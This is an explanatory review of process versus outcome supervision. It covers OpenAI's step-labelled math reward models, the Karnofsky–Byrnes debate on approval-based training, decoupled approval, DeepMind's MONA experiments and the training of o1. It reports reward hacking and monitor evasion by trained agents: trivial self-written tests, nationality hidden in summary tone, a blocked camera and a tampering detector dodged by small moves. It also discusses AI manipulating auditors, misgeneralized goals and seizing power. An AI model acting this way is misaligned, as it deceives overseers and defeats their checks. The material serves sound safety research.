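Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback than DeepMind had. They generated solutions with a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained on human preferences but had some extra training on mathematical text. The problems came from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. DeepMind had tested its models on the pre-algebra problems in MATH without training on them, and the models got 60% to 70% wrong under every type of supervision.

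The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A step counted as positive if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and made progress. It was neutral if it met the other conditions but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The labellers knew the right answer but, unlike DeepMind's annotators, did not see a worked solution, because OpenAI didn't want to bias them towards one approach. In a July 2023 talk, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman said that many of the labellers were doctoral students in mathematics and physics who wanted a job like a teaching assistantship but with slightly better pay.

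At first the labellers built up a solution by judging several possible next steps at each point. This was slow, and they often ended up with long runs of reasonable statements that barely advanced the solution. This phase produced only about 5% of the final labels. OpenAI then gave labellers complete solutions and had them stop at the first step they rated negative.

Stopping there also made the comparison with outcome supervision fairer. If a solution is correct, both kinds of supervision show that every step is fine. If it is wrong, both show that there is a mistake somewhere, and the step labels add only its location. Labels beyond the first mistake would have given process supervision a further advantage. They would also have taken more work, whereas anyone who judges a solution without an answer key already has to look for the first mistake.

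OpenAI collected labels over ten rounds. In each round, it generated many solutions with the model, scored them with the current PRM, and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones that had a wrong answer. Each of these must have contained at least one mistake that the PRM had missed, so labelling it was likely to improve the PRM, which OpenAI retrained after each round. Only 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer, although 73% of the labelled steps were correct. Process supervision therefore also relied on answer checking, which was used to select the solutions that people labelled.

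### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

The test set was 500 MATH problems kept out of training. The model wrote 1,860 solutions per problem, and each reward model chose one. The PRM's choice had the right answer on 78.2% of problems and the ORM's on 72.4%, while the most common answer was right on 69.6%. The PRM's lead over both grew as the number of solutions increased.

The PRM was good at finding rare correct solutions. One problem was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which the model got right in only about one in a thousand attempts. The PRM still gave its highest score to a valid derivation of the answer, −√3.

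The PRM missed a mistake in another problem, in which Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. What is the chance that the bags end up with the same contents? The model counted five ways out of 30 for them to exchange balls of the same colour, and answered 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him and can return either one, so the answer is 1/3.

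When Lightman and colleagues divided the problems into five groups by difficulty, the PRM was ahead in all of them. On the easiest group, the ORM did slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scored highly. The PRM did not have this problem on the same solutions.

Some MATH problems are discussed online and may have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers also used questions from exams released after they had assembled that data. These were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for university credit, and the AMC mathematics competitions. The reward models chose from 100 solutions per question.

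| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam, including chemistry and physics, which its training problems did not cover. But the ORM did worse than a simple vote on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead over voting came entirely from the competition questions. So part of the PRM's nine-point lead over the ORM is due to the ORM's poor performance. The PRM beat the better of the two alternatives on each exam by four to nine points, and one question on a 45-question exam is worth more than two points.

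### Separating the effect of the step labels

The large reward models were trained on very different data. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger than the PRM's and consisted of 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem. Lightman and colleagues could not sensibly train the ORM on the PRM's solutions alone, since nearly all of those were wrong. The scores of 78.2% and 72.4% are therefore the best OpenAI achieved with each method, and the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

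To do that, the researchers repeated the comparison with models that had used about 200 times less computing power in pretraining. Human labels for this would have cost too much, so the large PRM did the labelling. It treated a step as wrong if it gave the "negative" label a probability above 20%. The researchers took between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of label:

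- a label for each step up to the first mistake, from the large PRM
- one label for the whole solution, which was positive only if the large PRM accepted every step
- one label for the whole solution, from an automatic check of the answer

When each reward model chose from 500 solutions, the models trained on step labels did best at every training-set size. With the largest sets, whole-solution labels from the PRM came second and labels from checking the final answer came last. The PRM's whole-solution labels did better than answer checks because only answer checks reward right answers reached by luck. Step labels did better still because they show where the mistake is. OpenAI thought the PRM's whole-solution labels were the more relevant baseline because it considered lucky answers unusually common in MATH.

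This is the best evidence in the paper that step labels help, because nothing else differs between the reward models. Its weakness is that a model provided the labels in place of humans. The advantage also may not last, since Lightman said in the talk that the part due to more detailed feedback "maybe could be closed with a lot more data". That matters because a program can produce outcome labels for almost nothing when the answer is known, while human step labels remain expensive.

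In the experiments with small models, concentrating on convincing wrong answers was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions at random. The researchers tried to improve on this by retraining the model that selected solutions as they went along, but the process was unstable and they could not work out why.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and DeepMind's mainly to the amount of step feedback. OpenAI's dataset, PRM800K, has about 80 times as many labels as DeepMind's. In OpenAI's small-scale experiments, a reward model trained with a little process supervision did about as well as one trained with a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison DeepMind had made. With more step labels, process supervision did better.

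Uesato and colleagues wrote that outcome supervision needed less labelling in DeepMind's experiment, while Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision had needed less data. Both claims are defensible. DeepMind's PRM learned from 1,560 annotated solutions, in addition to what it carried over from the ORM. The ORM learned from 96 solutions for each training problem, or roughly 680,000 in total, but a program labelled all of them.

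OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits DeepMind's results. DeepMind's PRM already did slightly better than its ORM when both chose among the same model's solutions, with 14.1% wrong answers against 14.8%. But OpenAI also changed the model and the problems, and nobody repeated the GSM8K experiment with 80 times the labels. The small-scale results suggest that process supervision can help without a model as large as GPT-4. Problem difficulty is harder to rule out as a cause, because OpenAI ran its comparison only on models trained on MATH.

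### The negative alignment tax

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision "incurs a negative alignment tax". They considered it the safer method because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, and it also performed better in their experiments. In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI added "at least in the math domain" and hoped that the result would encourage wider adoption. Both documents acknowledged that nobody knew whether the result would hold in other domains.

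The performance half of this claim is well supported by the PRM's 78.2% against the ORM's 72.4%, the fresh exams and the controlled comparison. The safety half is argued but not measured, because OpenAI graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers and did not report trace error. The paper therefore doesn't show how often the solutions the PRM chose were sound from beginning to end. It seems likely that they were, given how a PRM scores solutions and the low trace error DeepMind had found with one, but DeepMind's ORM had done nearly as well.

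The claim also leaves out the cost of the labels. OpenAI defined the tax as reduced performance. For a company choosing between methods, the tax would also include extra expense, which makes it less certain whether the tax is positive or negative. Lightman said that the labels were very expensive and that the team got only one attempt at the full process with GPT-4. Harder mathematics would need labellers with more expertise, who are scarcer and cost more. Lightman had considered having GPT-4 judge the steps instead, but called the results so far inconclusive.

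### The solution writer stayed the same

The model that wrote the solutions in OpenAI's experiment did not learn from step rewards, although a reader could easily think so from the company's announcement, which begins by saying that it had trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". The same GPT-4 model wrote the solutions for the PRM, the ORM and the majority vote, and the researchers deliberately did no reinforcement learning on it. They had briefly fine-tuned it on its own solutions, selected by their final answers, to teach it to put each step on a new line.

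The 78.2% therefore shows that a PRM is better at picking a good solution from a large pool, but not that step rewards would make a model write better solutions. In the talk, Lightman called using the data to train better solution writers an "open question". Lightman also found it puzzling that GPT-4 could learn to recognise wrong steps but still wrote them.

The PRM selected solutions well even with 1,860 to choose from, but it could still work poorly as a source of training rewards, because a model in training can adapt to its grader's mistakes. If the PRM's scores were the reward, a high score for a solution with a mistake like the one about the coloured balls would make that mistake more likely in future.

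DeepMind had trained solution writers on step scores, with unremarkable results. The clearest measure is how often a model is wrong when it writes a single solution, without a reward model to choose among several. For models first trained on human solutions, Uesato and colleagues reported 41.1% wrong answers before further training, 35.0% after final-answer training, 34.4% after PRM training and 31.2% after ORM training. Training on step scores was barely better than training on answer checks, and worse than training with a reward model that had learned from answers. DeepMind's PRM had few human labels, so a PRM trained on OpenAI's data might have done better, but OpenAI did not test this in its paper.

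Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) got a more favourable result for accuracy in a small experiment, reported in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and used a program to compare its steps with the calculations in the reference solutions. The model got 63.7% of the test problems right when trained with step rewards alone, against 53.8% with answer rewards alone. But on a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of the step-rewarded model's reasoning traces were logically valid, compared with 40% for the answer-rewarded model.

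## Approving plans before seeing their results: Karnofsky, Byrnes and MONA

A wrong line of algebra does no harm while someone checks it, but when an AI agent sends emails or edits files, its steps have effects. Rewarding the agent based on those effects can reinforce steps that nobody would have approved. In August 2022, Karnofsky proposed training such systems on how good their plans look to people before they are carried out. Researchers at Google DeepMind later turned much the same idea into an algorithm called MONA and tested it.

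### Karnofsky's version

Karnofsky asked how an AI company could make transformative AI safe if it expected to build it within about a year. He defined transformative AI as AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. One of his suggestions was process-based optimization, an idea he credited mainly to Christiano. The company would ask the system for a plan that looks good to people and reward it based on whether they thought the plan made sense, regardless of how well the plan worked.

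A system rewarded for results can raise its reward by interfering with anything that affects those results, including things its supervisors never look at. If the reward depends only on approval of a plan, the system has to influence the person who reads and judges the plan. Karnofsky thought this would greatly reduce a major source of risk, since approving a plan is simpler than carrying it out in the world. But the system could still try to manipulate the person who approves the plan. Karnofsky presented the method as a way to build limited systems that might help with cybersecurity or safety research, or check the work of other AI systems.

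### Byrnes's reconstruction

In 2023, Byrnes worked out what a developer would have to do to train a system this way:

1. The system thinks in isolation, without internet access or contact with people. It can use a stored copy of the web.
2. It proposes a single step. This can be a request to people or something a simple program could do at once, such as sending a particular email.
3. For a small share of proposals, the developers freeze everything and audit the proposal before anyone carries it out. They might have the system produce several alternatives and compare them.
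4. They use the verdict to adjust only the thinking that led to this proposal. Training treats all earlier steps as fixed.

The system then carries on. Most proposals go through without an audit, so it can work in the outside world by itself for long periods, but the developers never train it on the results.

Suppose a system designing cheaper lidar finds a password to a supplier's computers, runs extra simulations on them unnoticed, and produces a better design. Training on the quality of the design would make the system more likely to take other people's computing power again, and to do so more boldly and secretly as its skill grew. Under the scheme Byrnes describes, an auditor would judge the proposal to log in before the simulations ran. A careless auditor might approve it, but the better design could not increase the reward.

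Byrnes concluded that the scheme solves this problem. A system might slip out of isolation a little, benefit and learn to do it more, but he thought ordinary computer security could prevent this. A more serious difficulty is that audits teach a system to oversell its proposals, and its explanations could gradually turn into manipulation or false claims that auditors can't check. Karnofsky replied that overselling a proposal is not the kind of habit that leads an AI system to escape human control, and Byrnes was inclined to agree.

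### Hidden thinking and unintended goals

Auditors see the proposal but not the hours of thinking that may have gone into it, and training reinforces whatever thinking produces the best-rated proposals. Byrnes expected that thinking to include setting subgoals, inventing new strategies and predicting how auditors will react. A system good at all of these has most of the abilities it would need to plan an escape.

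Whether it would try depends on its goals. The training rewards it only for doing well in the next audit. But auditors approve a proposal partly because of the consequences they expect, so a system can predict their verdicts better by forecasting those consequences itself. Byrnes thought the system would probably come to want some of those consequences for their own sake. This would be goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to different behaviour in new situations. As long as wanting those consequences also helps the system pass audits, training strengthens the goal. It could stop helping when the system first gets a real chance to seize power, and a capable system might succeed before any audit could correct it.

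Karnofsky agreed that this could happen but considered it "noticeably less likely" than trouble caused by rewarding unintended outcomes. He also suggested that approval-based training might leave a system with fewer misleading substitutes for the intended goal. Byrnes answered that this would only show that outcome-based training is even worse. His answer is fair if the question is whether a system is safe, but a company choosing between the two methods needs to know how their risks compare.

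They also disagreed about what kind of system would matter. Byrnes had in mind AI that learns much as a human brain does over a lifetime, mostly by reinforcement, and he warned that his conclusions might not apply to language models. He mostly shared Karnofsky's optimism about systems that learn almost entirely by imitating human text, because they would tend to make the kinds of plans people make. But he doubted that such systems could be transformative.

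### Why Byrnes expected a very large alignment tax

Byrnes was more concerned about how much capability this training would sacrifice. He compared a team required to train this way with a team free to build the most capable AI it could. For the systems of 2023, he thought the first team might do just as well or even better. He expected the alignment tax to become very large as AI approached the transformative level, possibly so large that the safer system could do nothing significant.

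He explained the problem by asking readers to imagine writing an email while believing that the world will end when they press Send. Their boss will then judge whether sending it would have been a good idea. Someone in this position would not care whether the recipient replied to the email or even read it. Even a bored or dishonest employee has to live with the consequences of their emails, but a system trained only on audits has no such reason to care whether the project moves forward.

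One difficulty is that the auditor may lack the context to judge a proposal. Suppose a system designing an aircraft proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. This may be the best possible question, but the auditor hasn't spent months on the design. Byrnes argued that the audit would have to be able to pick out this question, from perhaps a million similar ones, as the only one that helps. To do that, the auditor might have to redo much of the project.

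Information-gathering is harder still. A system might say it is unsure how to calculate the legal limit for laser pulses and ask to buy the relevant safety standard for $225. It might already know the answer and say otherwise because the request scores well. Auditors who can't inspect what the system knows can reward questions that look likely to resolve its uncertainty, but they can't tell which ones do.

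The remaining difficulty is that people may reject good moves they don't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played such a move against the champion Lee Sedol, the 37th of their second game. It looked like a mistake to top players, and an auditor would probably have marked it down, but it turned out to be brilliant.

Losing strategies like Move 37 is the clearest of these drawbacks, because the method is meant to stop a system from learning strategies that people can't endorse in advance. The other two depend more on how good the audits are. A system could explain the context in writing, but this would also give it more chances to mislead the auditors. The auditors don't have to identify the best proposal, since training on noisy scores can still improve a system if the scores favour useful steps on average. It is unclear how far such training can go before the system mainly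 learns to exploit the auditors' mistakes.

Byrnes reported that Karnofsky disagreed with him about the tax but did not give his reasons. Byrnes also said he was still worried that he had missed good counter-arguments.

### Decoupled approval

Before this exchange, researchers at DeepMind had developed a mathematical treatment of agents that can interfere with their own feedback. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, distinguished between the feedback a supervisor gives and the feedback an agent receives. In state s, the agent takes an action a and asks about an action k. The supervisor's true approval is δ(s, k), but the agent receives

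c(s′, k, δ(s, k))

where s′ is the state after action a, and c represents any corruption in that state. In ordinary training the agent asks about the action it takes, so k and a are the same. An action that corrupts the feedback can therefore raise its own score.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed drawing two actions separately from the same policy. The agent carries out one but learns only from feedback on the other. This has much the same effect as asking for approval before acting, but the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer.

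Suppose an agent is equally likely to do its job, which has a true approval of 1, or to press a button, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives that turn. In ordinary training, working scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10, so the agent learns to press it. With decoupled approval, the agent presses the button half the time regardless of which action it asks about. This adds an average of 5 to both scores, so working scores 6, pressing scores 5, and the agent learns to work.

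The corruption cancels out because it doesn't depend on the action being scored. Subtracting an average reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged for the same reason. The proof assumes that tampering raises every score by the same amount. An action that raises only its own score, such as persuading the supervisor that persuasion is good, would break this assumption. Uesato and colleagues considered the assumption too strong for many real settings.

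They tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which the distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback. The agent is supposed to collect apples, but it can also push the blocks and change its score. In the main task, the versions based on policy gradients and the comparison agents did as follows:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
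| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval without decoupling produced most of the improvement. Both approval methods train each action only on its own score, so training did not reward the agent for seeking out the blocks. Without decoupling, it still moved them when they were on its way to the apples. Penalizing detected tampering failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, evading the detector in 46% of episodes.

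The approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, so the experiment shows what a very well-informed supervisor could achieve, but not whether people could give approval that good.

### The MONA objective

In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar and colleagues asked whether developers can prevent bad behaviour even when they can't tell that it is happening. Their answer was that in some cases they can, by changing which rewards an action learns from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses action aᵢ in state sᵢ to maximize

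r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁ᵀ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ]

The first term is the reward for the current step. The rest is the expected reward from all later steps up to the last one, T, and γ is a discount that can make distant rewards count for less. This part lets an agent learn to set up a reward many steps ahead, whether or not anyone understands how. MONA replaces it with approval:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The optimization is myopic, covering only one step at a time, but the overseer considers later effects when approving an action. An agent can therefore still learn to carry out long plans if the overseer understands how each step helps. For training, the researchers split each attempt into one-step episodes, add the approval scores and apply the usual updates.

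Byrnes now treats MONA as another name for the proposal he analysed, though the two differ slightly. MONA allows an immediate reward, rᴵ, that depends on a real result, such as whether code passes a test. Byrnes's version corresponds to setting rᴵ to zero.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent can benefit from influencing the current state, reward and approval but, unlike an ordinary agent, not any later ones. MONA therefore removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, in which no single step is enough to get the undeserved reward. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

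### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments they had designed to allow multi-step hacking. Both methods used the same supervision and differed only in whether later rewards could affect earlier steps.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating consistently. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, MONA agents earned less training reward but did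 better on high-quality tests the researchers had kept back.

The model was already so good at these problems that the researchers had to tell it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They thought this affected its learning in subtle ways. But the instruction doesn't explain the difference between the methods, since both used it.

In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only that summary. A monitor penalized references to nationality. The researchers made up the data so that the "correct" decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

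MONA agents scored about that much, while ordinary agents scored more. Both almost completely avoided the monitor's penalties. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply and the MONA agents' did not. The ordinary agents had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. One summary fairly neutrally noted a Welsh applicant's income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, while the summary for an otherwise identical English applicant said the same figures left "very little disposable income".

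The penalties don't seem to have caused this. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training. The result is good evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals between steps, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes models to hide their reasoning.

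The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to push in only one. But it can use a box to block the camera and then push both boxes in.

The researchers took their approval scores from a policy that behaved as intended. An agent that looked one step ahead learned the right behaviour from these scores, but agents with longer horizons increasingly learned to block the camera. In further experiments with neural networks, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After training with MONA, it hacked in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. MONA also removed the hack from an agent that began by using it every time, so it doesn't work only by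 keeping agents from discovering hacks.

These environments are small, two of them with only two steps, and their designers knew what the hack would be. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction game, in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders sometimes tried this but ended up bidding competitively, as they did with MONA, so an incentive to hack does not guarantee that an agent will learn to do so. The researchers put this result in an appendix and suspected a problem with the training setup.

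### Keeping results out of the approval

MONA works only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on the results of the agent's action. To test this, the researchers gave each loan summary to a separate model that was not being trained, let it decide on the loan, and used the outcome as the approval score. The MONA agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary after all, because that steered the other model towards the rewarded decision.

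A developer could easily make this mistake, because simulating the rest of a task and scoring the result seems like a sensible way to estimate whether a step is useful, and it costs much less than asking people. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. At the safest end, overseers approve only steps that would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, so the researchers expected that developers would often do better to let overseers predict how useful a step will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. At the other end, overseers watch the whole task play out and calculate approval from the final reward, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

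Better forecasts can also bring the problem back. If the overseer used a prediction market to score loan summaries, traders might notice the hidden signal in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders rated it highly.

### The performance cost and a follow-up

An agent trained with MONA can do better than one that imitates people. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, if approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each possible action, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. At each step, it can choose a better action than the expert would have. With ideal approval it would find the best possible strategy, but that requires an overseer who already knows the value of every move. The researchers accept much of Byrnes's argument about surprising moves like AlphaGo's,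 and say that a MONA agent would have difficulty learning such a move or be unable to learn it.

Their experiments don't measure this loss. In the coding and loan environments, the extra reward that MONA gave up came from cheating, and neither environment contained a good strategy that people could not understand. Camera Dropbox does show the effect of poor approval. As the researchers added more noise to the approval scores, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, and longer horizons made hacking more likely. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon still gave good performance without hacking. The researchers could find that horizon because they knew what hacking looked like, but a developer worried about undetected hacks would not have that advantage.

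MONA doesn't stop single-step hacks. In the coding environment, for example, an agent could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The researchers advise making steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, which could severely restrict very capable systems. They also acknowledge that goals acquired in some other way might lead a system to pursue hacks that its training never rewarded. MONA therefore leaves Byrnes's concern about misgeneralization largely unresolved.

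Farquhar and colleagues published MONA at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, but did not recommend it for the systems of the time. They thought developers should first try to get better at detecting reward hacking and correct it when they found it. But they warned against using a monitor as part of the reward in ordinary training, because a capable agent can learn to evade it. For instance, if an agent trained to make money started sending malicious code, a penalty from a code scanner might teach it to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. MONA would not reward compression unless it made the step look better to the agent's overseer.

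In a real application, people would probably train a model to supply most of the approval scores, and it would make mistakes. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, began to test this by repackaging the public code and training two classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or hacking. Heath used the difference between their predictions as the approval score. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent.

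Heath attributes the low figure to too little training, which is plausible because the agent had 1,536 training steps and the original had about a million. But the short training also makes the absence of hacking hard to interpret. An agent that usually fails to get even one box into the hole has had little chance to learn that it could score with two by blocking the camera.

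## OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, fifteen months after it reported that step labels produced better reward models. Several of the researchers behind that result helped build o1, but OpenAI didn't mention step labels when it described how it trained the model.

### What OpenAI disclosed

In its announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI wrote that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its reasoning trace productively. The model learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when it got stuck.

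One graph showed that o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose with the computing power OpenAI used for reinforcement learning. A second showed that accuracy also rose with the computing power the model used to answer. Both plotted computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step along the axis multiplied it by the same factor.

The second graph showed that a developer could get better answers from a finished model by letting it think for longer. Noam Brown, a member of the o1 team who had earlier worked on poker-playing AI, thought this mattered more than what o1-preview could already do, because it was a largely untapped way to improve models. He said so in an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

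The exam was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 questions for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. The table also gives scores on MATH, the collection of problems OpenAI had used in 2023. GPT-4o was the company's main general-purpose model at the time.

| Model | How it answered | AIME 2024 | MATH |
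| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | One attempt | 9.3% | 60.3% |
| o1-preview | One attempt | 44.6% | 85.5% |
| o1 | One attempt | 74.4% | 94.8% |
| o1 | Most common answer of 64 | 83.3% | – |
| o1 | Best of 1,000, chosen by a learned scoring function | 93% | – |

These figures come mostly from the announcement's appendix. The main text gives GPT-4o's AIME average as 12%, without explaining the difference.

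In 2023, OpenAI reached 78.2% on MATH by making 1,860 attempts at each problem and using a PRM to choose among them. o1 did much better with a single attempt. The underlying model had presumably improved too, but GPT-4o's score suggests that this explains only part of the gain.

The scores are now of historical interest, because school competitions no longer challenge the strongest models. In 2024, OpenAI already considered MATH too easy to separate the best models, and AIME soon became too easy as well. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI reported that a model small enough to run on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory beat o3-mini, one of o1's successors, on competition mathematics. That summer another OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models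 Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the model's developers had extended its thinking time from seconds to hours.

### What is known about the reward

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it did not explain how it calculated the reward. In the o1 system card, a safety report published the same day, OpenAI (2024) described the training data in general terms and wrote that the models learned to "refine their thinking process, try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". A model could learn these habits from rewards for individual steps or from rewards for final answers.

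A more direct description came in December, when OpenAI announced a way for customers to train its reasoning models on their own tasks. In OpenAI's video *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, a presenter explained that the model gets room to think, OpenAI grades its final answer, and training reinforces "lines of thinking that led to correct answers" and makes those that led to wrong answers less likely. OpenAI warns in its developer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, that the method can't help a model that never succeeds at the task. The method is outcome supervision, but OpenAI was describing a service for finished models and may have built o1 itself differently.

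OpenAI later trained Deep Research, an agent that gathers information from the web, using "the same reinforcement learning methods behind OpenAI o1", according to a company statement quoted in Interconnects' *RL backlog*. The company also described this training as end-to-end, which normally means that a reward for the finished task affects everything the model did along the way. Stuhlmüller and Byun had expected this arrangement to score best.

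OpenAI still used reward models to choose among o1's outputs. It used a learned scoring function to pick the best of 1,000 AIME solutions, and used one again when a version of o1 with extra programming training entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. For each problem, the system wrote many candidate programs and submitted 50, selected using test cases and the scoring function. It scored 213 points, while submitting programs at random would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI did not say whether it trained the scoring function on step labels or on answers, or whether it used the function to train o1. The function may therefore have been a PRM, used to choose among solutions as PRMs were in 2023.

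Some of the people who made the case for step labels must know whether o1 learned from step rewards, but none of them appears to have answered that question publicly. OpenAI credits Lightman, Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and Ilya Sutskever, who all co-wrote the 2023 work, as foundational contributors to o1. The same list includes Francis Song, who co-wrote DeepMind's 2022 comparison.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Lightman said he had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve its models' mathematics, and that his team had built "various different bespoke systems" to do so. Then a model trained with the o1 method scored higher on their mathematics tests than any of those systems. He didn't name the systems, but they probably included the 2023 PRM. If so, process supervision had lost its performance advantage in the one field where OpenAI had measured a negative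 alignment tax.

The interviewers also asked whether the same method worked for tasks whose answers are hard to check. Lightman replied by talking about what OpenAI hoped to learn from users.

### Tree search or one long trace

News of an OpenAI project called Q* leaked in November 2023, and outsiders began guessing how it worked. One popular theory was that it combined a process reward model (PRM) with tree search. In such a system, the model writes several possible next steps, the PRM scores them, and a program continues from only the best ones. Checking answers can't guide this search by itself, because an unfinished solution has no answer to check.

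It was reasonable to think that o1 used a PRM to guide a search. OpenAI had just shown that a PRM could pick out rare correct solutions. AlphaGo had combined learning with a search through possible moves, and without time to search it was noticeably worse than the best human players. Because o1 also improved with more thinking time, it seemed to be searching too.

Four days after o1's release, Lambert interpreted it as a system that searches while it answers, with one part generating steps and another verifying them, according to a summary in Personal Learnings' *Reading Room*. The online primer *OpenAI o1* similarly compares the model to AlphaGo, with records of successful searches becoming training examples for later models.

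The simpler guess was that o1 did any searching within one long trace, without a separate search program. The model would try an idea, see that it failed and try another. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers could teach this habit, because traces that recover from a mistake end in the right answer more often than traces that don't. *o1 a technical primer*, which draws on a reconstruction by the AI researcher Sasha Rush, calls this "the simplest possible way to incorporate search into LLMs", while acknowledging that nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how o1 worked.

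By December Lambert had changed his mind. In his Interconnects newsletter post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), he argued that the way OpenAI presented o1 made people think it used explicit search. In his slides, *Thoughts on reasoning*, he described o1 as "a lot of RL on verifiable outcomes" and said he did not think it used PRMs. The fine-tuning service was consistent with this view. The case for anything more complicated came largely from older papers and ideas about what advanced reasoning ought to look like.

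Most of the later evidence favours the simpler guess. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the search used in AlphaGo suited Go but didn't work in poker, whereas o1's way of thinking for longer was general. The team had discussed at length how to get a model to backtrack (notice an error and return to an earlier point). Eventually they let the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline", and backtracking appeared almost without further help. Brown called the approach clean and scalable, which would not fit a system that depended on hundreds of thousands of human step labels.

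DeepSeek's published method and other groups' attempts to reproduce it have since shown that a developer can reach this level of performance without step labels. Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that the evidence for "very high performance just using pure reinforcement learning" was now fairly clear. This makes the simpler account of o1, that it was trained with rewards for correct final answers, more plausible, though it can't establish what OpenAI did. Those rewards probably account for most of o1's performance, and step rewards may still have played a smaller part.

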